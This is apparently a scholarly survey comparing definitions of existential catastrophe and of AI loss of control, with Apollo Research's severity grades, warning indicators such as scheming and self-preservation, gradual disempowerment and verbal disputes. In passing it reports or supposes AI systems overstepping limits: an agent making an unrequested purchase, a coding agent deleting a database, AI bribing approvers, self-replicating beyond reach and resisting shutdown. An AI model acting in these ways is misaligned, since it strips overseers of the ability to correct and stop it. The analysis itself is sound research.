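An *ex ante* definition replaces value with expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had done. Helping someone across a road makes no difference to the expected value of humanity's future, so it no longer counts as a catastrophe. A takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape counts as one, even if people later escape.

This definition needs a set of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly a person's evidence supports each possibility. Two people with different evidence can therefore apply the same definition to the same event and reach different verdicts. Suppose one expert's evidence supports a 1% chance that people could reverse an AI takeover, and another's supports an 80% chance. If a reversal would restore everything, the takeover reduces expected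 value by 99% on the first expert's evidence and by 20% on the second's. Only the first expert would call it an existential catastrophe. Under an *ex post* definition, they would agree about which outcomes qualify and disagree only about how likely those outcomes are.

The definition must also explain what it means for an event to "bring about" a fall in expected value. Greaves illustrates the difficulty with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it. Advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else then finds compelling evidence of this. The discovery lowers the value they expect from the future, but intuitively it is only bad news, and the catastrophe was the takeover.

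Suppose that before the discovery people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is worth 0 points and a temporary one 100, so expected value is 90. There are two ways to work out how the discovery changes it:

- **Conditioning** is the usual way to update on news. It discards every possibility in which the event does not happen and rescales the rest. People would hardly ever find compelling evidence of a permanent regime unless the regime was permanent, so expected value drops from 90 to nearly 0. The discovery would count as an existential catastrophe.
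- **Imaging** asks what would follow if the event happened. It takes the probability of each possibility in which the event does not happen and moves it to what would have been the case if it had, while leaving everything that the event does not cause as it was. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so the 90% chance of a temporary regime remains 90%. It moves to possibilities in which the regime is temporary and the evidence is misleading. Expected value stays at 90, and the discovery does not count.

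Greaves therefore uses imaging. Let V be the expected value of humanity's future, V(C) its expected value after imaging on an event C, and V(X) its expected value after imaging on immediate, painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if V − V(C) > α(V − V(X)), where α is the large fraction, such as 50%.

The answer depends on how fully one describes the event. With the probabilities above, imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" would reduce expected value from 100 to 90, which is far too little. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed" would reduce it to 0.

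Evidential probabilities create a further problem when people already know about a catastrophe. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover. Imaging on the takeover would then change nothing, so the takeover would seem not to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence people had before it happened.

The main alternative is to use objective chances at the scale of ordinary events. President Kennedy meant chances of this kind when he put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The chance that a secret lock-in is permanent is high whether or not anyone knows about it, so an existential catastrophe could simply be a large fall in expected value between two dates. But it is unclear which theory should supply the chances, since psychology and political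 science might give different ones. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but accepts that others could reasonably choose differently.

Finally, Greaves requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, the definition would cover a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh all the good expected afterwards, but the harm would be over. Greaves accepts that the case is unrealistic, and adds permanence to focus the definition on the disasters people actually worry about.

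### Lost potential

Bostrom (2013) and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, so it matters whether potential differs from expected value. Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential".

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing would reduce it, since even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. More importantly, a dictatorship that humanity had a 1% chance of escaping would not reduce potential at all, because the best future would still be possible.

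Potential could instead mean the value humanity could expect if it followed the best available course of action, a reading Ord also considers. Greaves objects that many of the disasters in question are disasters because people will not follow that course. For example, an event that makes people very likely to hand power to a permanent dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential on this reading, because the reading assumes that people will choose well.

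The remaining option is to weight each future by its probability, which makes potential the same as expected value. Greaves therefore considers the two approaches equivalent on the best understanding of "potential". She says the argument is not conclusive, and it does depend on rejecting the other readings. Someone who cares especially about keeping options open could reply that a free humanity that will probably waste its future has not lost the same thing as one that is not free, even if the expected value is identical, and Ord's word "potential" expresses that difference.

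The table applies five of the definitions to four cases, assuming that value means the total welfare of everyone who ever lives.

| Case | Extinction of the human species | Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | Loss of value (*ex post*) | Loss of expected value (*ex ante*) | Loss of the best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, sentient AIs replace humans | Yes | No | No | No | No |
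| A dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of escape, and people soon escape | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of escape, and nobody ever does | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helping someone cross a road leads to a permanent dictatorship | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### Where values enter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world. Two experts could therefore use the same definition and agree on every fact, yet disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

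Experts might disagree about population ethics, which deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose humanity has an even chance of settling space, and its future is worth 100 points if it does and 10 if it stays on Earth. The expected value of its future is then 55. An event that permanently ruled out space settlement would reduce that to 10, a loss of 82%. On the total view, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and everyone on Earth lived well. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not how many of them there are, might see no loss.

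On other views, extinction itself may not be bad. On "person-affecting" views, outcomes are judged by how they affect particular people, and Greaves notes that it is less clear what these views imply about extinction, which prevents future people from existing. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord sometimes took comfort when he was younger in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad, since people who never exist cannot suffer. Some philosophers give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and others think humanity harms animals so much that its early end would be a gain.

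Greaves's formula gives absurd results for anyone who thinks humanity's future is worse than nothing. If the future is worth −10 points, extinction is worth 0 and α is 50%, an event qualifies as an existential catastrophe when the loss of value is greater than −5 points. An event that changes nothing qualifies because the loss is 0, but extinction doesn't because the loss is −10, which is a gain of 10. Greaves limits the definition to people who think extinction is enormously bad and says that others would need a different benchmark. Those others may still want the term, since many of them would regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe of the same order.

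Definitions also differ on whether replacement by AI counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that AI systems replace humanity and build a civilisation of sentient minds with excellent lives. Greaves would not count this as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition might not cover it either, because *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, explains that his "humanity" includes any new moral agents that people create. Kasirzadeh deliberately uses "humanity" where Bostrom refers to intelligent life, because most writing about AI risk is concerned with what happens to people. On that wording, the replacement would be an existential catastrophe however well the AIs lived. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as 50% and 5%, because they define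 the term differently.

What counts as an existential disaster can also depend on the interests of people now alive. Bostrom considers the assumption that a desirable posthuman world must include as many of them as possible. On that assumption, a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would die before it was complete. Bostrom leaves open whether the assumption is right.

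*Democratising Risk* argues that abstract definitions hide moral assumptions like these, and proposes separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have also suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Greaves does not think either kind is clearly better for discussion. People with different values can agree about which events meet a descriptive definition and still disagree about how bad those events are, while with an evaluative definition the reverse is true. A descriptive definition is clearly better for comparing probabilities, because two estimates can then differ only because of beliefs about the world. But the only purely descriptive definitions Greaves found are based on extinction, so they leave out permanent dictatorships.

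### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI by how the disaster unfolds. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or damages it beyond recovery. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until a modest shock causes collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices have become entry points for cyberattacks. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival on its own. Then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash,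 and riots follow. People no longer trust one another or their institutions enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The most serious objection that Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed many times without killing off humanity or preventing recovery elsewhere. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a health crisis in one region quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Kasirzadeh also describes the scenario's collapse in detail but says little about why nobody could ever rebuild. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Without them or something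 similar, it remains a possibility with no good estimate of its probability.

Kasirzadeh uses one definition of existential catastrophe for both the decisive and accumulative hypotheses, and presents the accumulative hypothesis as "a different causal pathway" to it. The concept has included gradual routes from the beginning, since Bostrom's whimpers are gradual by definition. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh treats as a leading proponent of the decisive view, describes climate change as a gradual process in the same book.

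If a definition requires a single event, it still matters how the value is lost. Suppose that 20 separate AI-driven disruptions each remove 10% of the remaining expected value. Together they destroy 88% of it, but each falls well below a 50% threshold, so none is an existential catastrophe by the *ex ante* definition. If a final shock then caused a permanent collapse and destroyed the last 12%, only that shock would count as one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had noticed a similar problem with defining existential catastrophe as extinction. In their example, an inescapable regime lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone, but the worst of the damage occurs long before the eruption.

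Greaves's version with objective chances measures the fall in expected value between two dates, so it would capture all 20 disruptions without anyone having to pick out a decisive one. It would also suit gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems little by little.

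## Loss of control: competing definitions and attempts to grade it

Gradual disempowerment is one of several situations called loss of control. The term also covers an AI system that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot reach, and some definitions are broad enough to include a shopping assistant that buys something without asking. In each case people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, at least for a while. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) also includes cases where an institution legitimately deploys an AI agent that then pursues its task beyond the limits its operators intended.

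Definitions of loss of control differ over how capable the AI must be, what people must lose, whether they could regain it and how much harm must follow. They rarely set a minimum death toll or financial loss.

### Definitions from governments and research bodies

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code's list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals (reproduced in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

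The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has changed its definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

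Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected many other definitions. RAND, an American research institute, describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A 2024 report by the company Gladstone AI describes a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety described systems that operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks.

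American lawmakers use the term too. California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. The bill counts any one of seven kinds of behaviour as loss of control, including acting contrary to instructions, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown.

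| Definition | How capable the AI must be | What people lose | Can they regain it? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | General-purpose model | Ability to direct, modify or shut down | Not specified | None in the definition itself |
| Safety Report 2025 | General-purpose | Anyone's control | No clear path | Not specified |
| Safety Report 2026 | General-purpose | Anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or never | Not specified |
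| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Obedience to instructions, rules or intended goals | Not specified | Harm to humanity, probably for one behaviour only |
| RAND | General-purpose and autonomous | Adequate oversight | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic |
| Gladstone | Able to escape all containment | Ability to contain its impact | No, by implication | Not specified |
| Shanghai statement | General-purpose | Anyone's control | Not specified | Catastrophic and existential risk |

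The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is the broadest. It lists seven behaviours, the last of which is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". That condition seems, from the grammar, to apply only to the last behaviour, so the other six need not harm anyone. On that reading, a chatbot that wrote 120 words when its operator asked for 100 would be out of control. The list's advantage is that officials could test for each behaviour long before an AI system did serious damage.

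At the other extreme, some researchers cited by Stix and colleagues refer to superintelligence when describing the risk of losing control. This focuses on the most dangerous systems but excludes a less intelligent one that shuts down a power grid and resists removal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which would include such a system.

Definitions also differ over whether people must lose control of an AI system or oversight of it. Oversight means knowing what the system is doing well enough to check it, and control means being able to change what it does. Engineers who could watch an AI system run a power grid but had no way to override it would have lost control. If they instead had a working off switch but no idea what the system was doing, they would have lost oversight. The evaluation organisation METR writes of AI "operating beyond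 human oversight", which fits the second case better than the first.

The word "or" makes the EU definition wider than it looks, because a model that followed every instruction but could not be shut down would meet it, even though people would still largely control it. The definition is also hard to apply to models that developers publish for anyone to download, because whoever runs a copy can shut it down but nobody can shut down every copy.

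Definitions of loss of control differ on whose control counts. Both editions of the Safety Report require a system to be outside "anyone's" control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. If criminals stole a model and used it for fraud, the theft could count under this definition. It would not count under either edition of the Safety Report, because the criminals could still steer the model.

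### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

The Safety Report's new wording adds some cases and removes others. The 2025 definition asks whether there is a clear path to regaining control, which depends on what people know at the time. Suppose an AI system spreads across thousands of servers, nobody can see how to remove it for a week, and then an engineer finds a cheap fix. The 2025 definition would cover that week, but the 2026 definition probably would not, because regaining control turned out to be cheap.

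Suppose everyone knows how to stop the system, but doing so would mean shutting down every data centre in Europe for a month. The 2025 definition arguably excludes this case because the path to regaining control is clear, whereas the 2026 definition includes it because that path is extremely costly. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left this kind of case open. The new wording settles it, but doesn't give a figure for "extremely costly" or specify who must bear the cost.

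Regaining control is also different from repairing the damage. If an AI system erased a country's medical records and an engineer then switched it off, the 2026 definition would exclude the disaster because people had easily regained control, even though the records were still gone.

Neither edition's definition requires the AI to do harm. An AI system that only composed music would meet both if nobody could remove it from the internet. It would meet the Shanghai statement's definition only if it also posed a catastrophic risk. Barrett and colleagues cite a researcher, Gomez, who regards losing control of an AI system as a psychological harm in itself. Researchers more commonly treat loss of control as a hazard, a possible cause of harm, so they can consistently think that it is likely and that catastrophe is not.

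Older industries have no standard definition of "loss of control" that AI researchers could borrow. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may be able to correct. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing container of radioactive material.

Barrett and colleagues adapt a method from safety engineering, in which control is lost when a system with controls operates outside its safety limits. This definition usefully covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous. But it also includes ordinary engineering failures, since a system can briefly exceed a safety limit without hurting anyone.

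### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what people mean by loss of control from the disasters they describe. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning detailed stories or arguments about how AI could bring about some outcome. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each scenario fitted at least one of four definitions. These came from the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda whose wording closely resembles the Safety Report's. Forty scenarios fitted, but only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost.

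The researchers wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting that process to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

They used economic cost to measure both, and converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

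score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the costs vary widely, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

To find a lower boundary, the researchers turned to a 2011 assessment by the US government, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.146 and the logarithm of 550 trillion is 14.740, so the boundary falls at 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of that in the literature, so they placed the line for illustration. The boundaries produce three grades:

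- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience, are easy to contain and fall below the $1.4 billion boundary.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are hard, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest possible severity that nobody can ever contain, such as human extinction.

The table lists the researchers' cost estimates, with scores worked out from their formula.

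| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |
| Engineered pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Decades of economic dislocation after people shut down automated companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| Simultaneous release of biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
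| Security software that locks people out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Long blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| AI system that steals money and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |

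Several of the estimates rely on historical comparisons. For the biological weapons, the researchers averaged two estimates of the cost of COVID-19. For the security software, they imagined Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria striking the whole United States, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion.

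### How well the grades hold up

The method's main flaw is that its two axes, severity and persistence, are not independent. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both because the scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence to estimate its cost separately. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the points lie along a diagonal line and the graph contains no more information than a ranking by cost.

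They defend using cost to measure persistence by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. But total cost depends on both how intense a disaster is and how long it lasts, so it cannot show how much is due to each. For example, an AI system might launch missiles, kill a million people within an hour and then shut down, which would be severe but not persistent. Another might persist for decades on household devices and only slow them slightly. Neither case could be distinguished by cost alone from an event of moderate severity and persistence.

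Uuk and colleagues summarise Bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. The summary doesn't match the scores, because the engineered pandemic scores 96 on both.

The middle grade, Bounded, is also extremely wide. It includes both the pandemic and the email assistant, though the pandemic would kill at least two billion people and cost about 19,000 times as much. The email assistant scenario barely falls in this grade. Its estimated cost is based on an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, developing an anxiety disorder and each needing $2,305 of treatment a year. If the increase were 0.2% of adults, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would be a Deviation.

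The low value the researchers put on a life has a larger effect. They valued each pandemic death at $50,000, so an event that did no other damage would have to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion. An AI-driven disaster that killed 20,000 people could therefore be a Deviation, even though 20,000 is 400 times California's threshold of 50 people.

Since none of the 12 scenarios cost less than $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues conclude that loss of control does not include Deviations. (A footnote puts the lowest cost at $30 billion, but their list includes scenarios costing $3 billion and $6.32 billion.) The sample is too small and unusual to support much of a conclusion. The 12 scenarios come from eight works, and half come from just two. People who write about the dangers of future AI also tend to choose large disasters, so the absence of smaller incidents from the sample doesn't show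 that the term "loss of control" excludes them.

Their argument from the EU Code is better. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that can use websites, bought a dozen eggs for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest ones. Read literally, the Code's definition would include this purchase, because nobody had reliably directed it. But the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the purchase could not have had one. The same reasoning would exclude the case of the coding agent that deleted a company's database.

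The grades do not cover disempowerment in which nobody dies. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out because of its "uncertain nature", yet two of their four extinction scenarios come from papers about it, one by the philosopher Leonard Dung and one by Carlsmith. Dung argues that AI will probably disempower humanity permanently and that extinction is the most likely form this would take. Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues costed both scenarios as extinction. Because their scale measures economic cost, a permanent takeover that left people alive and prosperous might score lower than the egg example.

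The three names are still useful, even if the scores are not. An expert who gives a probability for "loss of control" may be counting unwanted purchases and temporary blackouts, but one who specifies Strict loss of control is clearly excluding them.

### Grading the warning signs and the response

Apollo's grades describe outcomes, so they are little help to someone who wants to act before harm occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed warning levels from 0 to 5. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists the institute's seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift in a model's behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but differs from the one its developers intended.

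The main advantage of warning levels is that they can rise even when no harm has occurred. But a model can deceive a tester in a laboratory and remain entirely under the laboratory's control, so a warning is not a loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues report that an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. They also state that nobody has confirmed a case of the kind their own detection methods are meant to find. Both statements can be true if the recorded incidents are warnings.

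AI companies also look for warning signs of loss of control. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta considers under its 2026 policy whether a model can carry out AI research by itself and whether it can tell that it is being tested or monitored. Elon Musk's xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. A company can test for these before it releases a model, but passing the tests does not show that people will keep control of the model once millions use it.

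Uuk and colleagues examined how strong the evidence for such warnings is. They divided loss of control into eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and assessed 19 studies of them. They asked whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it and produced a result that would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They gave six of the properties the same rating. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies had opposing results, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

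The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the ratings do not describe the models of late 2026. The ratings are also narrow because Uuk and colleagues study only systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Read literally, the definition they adopt might already include any model whose behaviour its developers cannot reliably predict. Their restriction excludes systems that are merely unpredictable, as well as people who willingly hand decisions to AI.

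Gruetzemacher grades incidents by what people would have to do about them. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan would be useless, and the only option is to prepare society beforehand so that the situation never arises. If regaining control would be possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against people. A hostile AI system would adapt to each measure, so responders would need a planned series of steps, each more drastic than the last. If automated systems were accidentally competing for electricity too fast for anyone to intervene, responders could rely on circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

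Gruetzemacher then divides the responses into three classes:

- Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches.
- Class 1 includes shutting down networks and cutting off access to computing power.
- Class 2 includes shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage in order to prevent an existential one.

Class 0 fits poorly with the definition that Gruetzemacher adopts from the 2026 Safety Report, because if an automatic kill switch can end an incident, regaining control was probably not extremely costly. But the scheme shows more clearly than the definition that the difficulty of regaining control depends on society as well as on the AI. The same rogue system might be impossible to stop in a country with fully automated power stations, but only costly to stop in one where workers can turn the power off by hand.

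### Gradual disempowerment

All these schemes work best when something identifiable goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, describe a loss of control that might happen without any identifiable failure. They argue that incentives could cause the economy, culture and governments to each drift away from what people want, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

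For example, a company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors had. A ministry might let AI draft regulations because it was faster, and voters might get most of their news from AI because they preferred it. Each decision could be sensible for the people who made it. After thirty years of such decisions, people might be unable to change the direction of their society even though no AI system had ever disobeyed them.

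Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control. The 2025 Safety Report includes a "passive" form of loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI until oversight becomes impractical. Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, and Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment. Bollinger and colleagues describe the same process on a smaller scale. As AI agents prove useful, the people who supervise them check less of their work and unintentionally hand over authority.

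The official definitions don't settle the matter either. In the example, every company could still shut down its own AI managers, so on one reading of the EU definition, nobody has lost control. But doing so might bankrupt a company, and might cause a famine if a whole economy did it. The 2026 Safety Report's definition fits better because it accounts for such consequences.

A definition based on cost alone is too broad, however. Giving up electricity would also be ruinous, but most people would not say electricity is out of control, because people still decide what to use it for. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this problem by considering whether people can influence outcomes, though that is harder to measure than whether a machine has an off switch.

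The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main role in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen without the other two. For example, people might live comfortably and as they pleased while AI systems decided whether humanity ever left the solar system.

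### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues argue that most writers on loss of control never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must not be inevitable or depend on luck, so nobody controls the sunrise, and a lottery winner did not control winning. They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which can be a person, a company or humanity as a whole, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system".

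An entity has to meet four conditions to be in control:

- It must be able to set goals and change them. A traveller stuck in traffic can save a holiday by booking a later flight, but not by insisting on the original one.
- Its system needs a working control loop, which means that it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A driver with failed brakes can do the first two but not the third.
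- Its system needs "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. An air defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.
- The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal. A delivery company loses control of its parcels if a driver decides to steal them.

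The researchers express this as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" if a system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g. An entity is in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to it. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another. When the *Titanic* sank, the passengers who reached the lifeboats lost control of when they would arrive in New York and what they would bring, but not of whether they would survive.

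On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If courts receive too much AI-generated fake evidence, judges may be unable to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone or has any goal involving the courts. People could also remain in control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them, just as a shepherd controls a flock without steering every sheep.

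AI has already caused losses of control in this sense. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had reportedly produced the slogan, and none of the seven employees involved in the four-stage approval process flagged the problem. The company lost control of its goal of promoting the cup, but it could still respond, and it dismissed its chief executive.

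This definition is much clearer because it requires people to specify who has lost control and of what, but it includes nearly everything that goes wrong. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose control whenever they miss trains and governments lose control whenever they lose elections, and conclude that loss of control happens "all the time". They don't consider every loss harmful, since a broken thermostat does no damage on a mild day. They care about whether people can recover. The probability of loss of control in this sense would be 100%, and therefore uninformative, unless the estimate also specified a goal and a level of severity.

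The definition may also miss the most worrying cases. Suppose that AI systems ran the world and people gradually came to want only what the systems would provide. People would then set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues could reply that these goals conflicted with deeper ones, such as deciding humanity's future. But people might have given up the deeper goals too, and the definition doesn't depend on whether a goal is good.

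### Whether control is worth keeping

Most of these definitions assume that people have control to lose and that losing it is bad. According to Chin and colleagues, Lee (2021) rejects the idea of losing control, arguing that humans never had it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) make a related argument about society in general, that outsiders can disturb a complex system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that much of this disagreement is about framing. By their definition, someone who can shape a system's conditions so that it reliably produces a desired result has control, even without giving orders.

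The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questions whether control is always good. He argues that self-control usually is good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some kinds of control over AI might be wrong. Vacek (2023) responds that people should have considerable but limited control over AI.

The doubt applies even if AI systems have no interests of their own, because the people giving the orders may be the danger. Suppose a general orders an AI system to fire on peaceful protesters, and the system refuses, saving their lives. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would count the refusal as a loss of control because the system acted contrary to its operator's instructions. The EU definition would too, because the general has lost the ability to direct the model. The 2026 Safety Report's definition might also apply if nobody could override the system except at enormous cost.

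## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Two people could agree about everything that happened when an AI system refused to fire on protesters and still disagree about whether people had lost control of it. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes it roughly as a dispute that arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means.

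The best-known example of a dispute about words comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Separating the two meanings settles the dispute.

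If two experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century but expect the same events, their dispute is about the word "catastrophe". Another pair might disagree about the same claim because they expect different events, which makes their dispute about facts. Experts can also seem to agree because they use the same words. If two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but one means a million deaths and the other means extinction, they probably disagree a great deal about how likely each outcome is.

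### Banning the word

Speakers often can't define the words they use, so asking for definitions may not show whether a dispute is verbal. Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word instead. The two sides then look for a sentence without that word that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. The dispute was not wholly verbal if they find such a sentence, and probably was if they can't.

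If people still disagree after they stop using a disputed word, they disagree about more than its meaning. Jurors can disagree about whether the defendant was holding the knife without using the word "murderer". But astronomers discussing Pluto would have much less to disagree about without the word "planet", because they already agree about its size and orbit.

For questions such as "What is free will?", Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed term with two new ones. One side might define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and the other as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, and ask which of them moral responsibility requires and how valuable each is. If they agree on the answers, their dispute was verbal.

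If the two sides still disagree about which one is *really* freedom, Chalmers argues that the only question left is how people use the word, and that it would be "fetishistic" to value the answer for its own sake. His argument is convincing for the squirrel dispute. But he accepts that words matter when something else depends on them, as when a court decides what counts as murder. Whether 200 cyberattacks are "a single incident" under California's law is the same kind of question.

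The method can also fail when speakers have no other words for their disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this rarely happens in English, and only with very basic concepts.

### "AI catastrophe" without the word

Suppose Ruth says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe by the end of 2050, and Omar says it probably won't. To apply the test, they first stop using the word "catastrophe". They also stop using "disaster", "doom" and "existential", since otherwise they could continue the same argument in other words.

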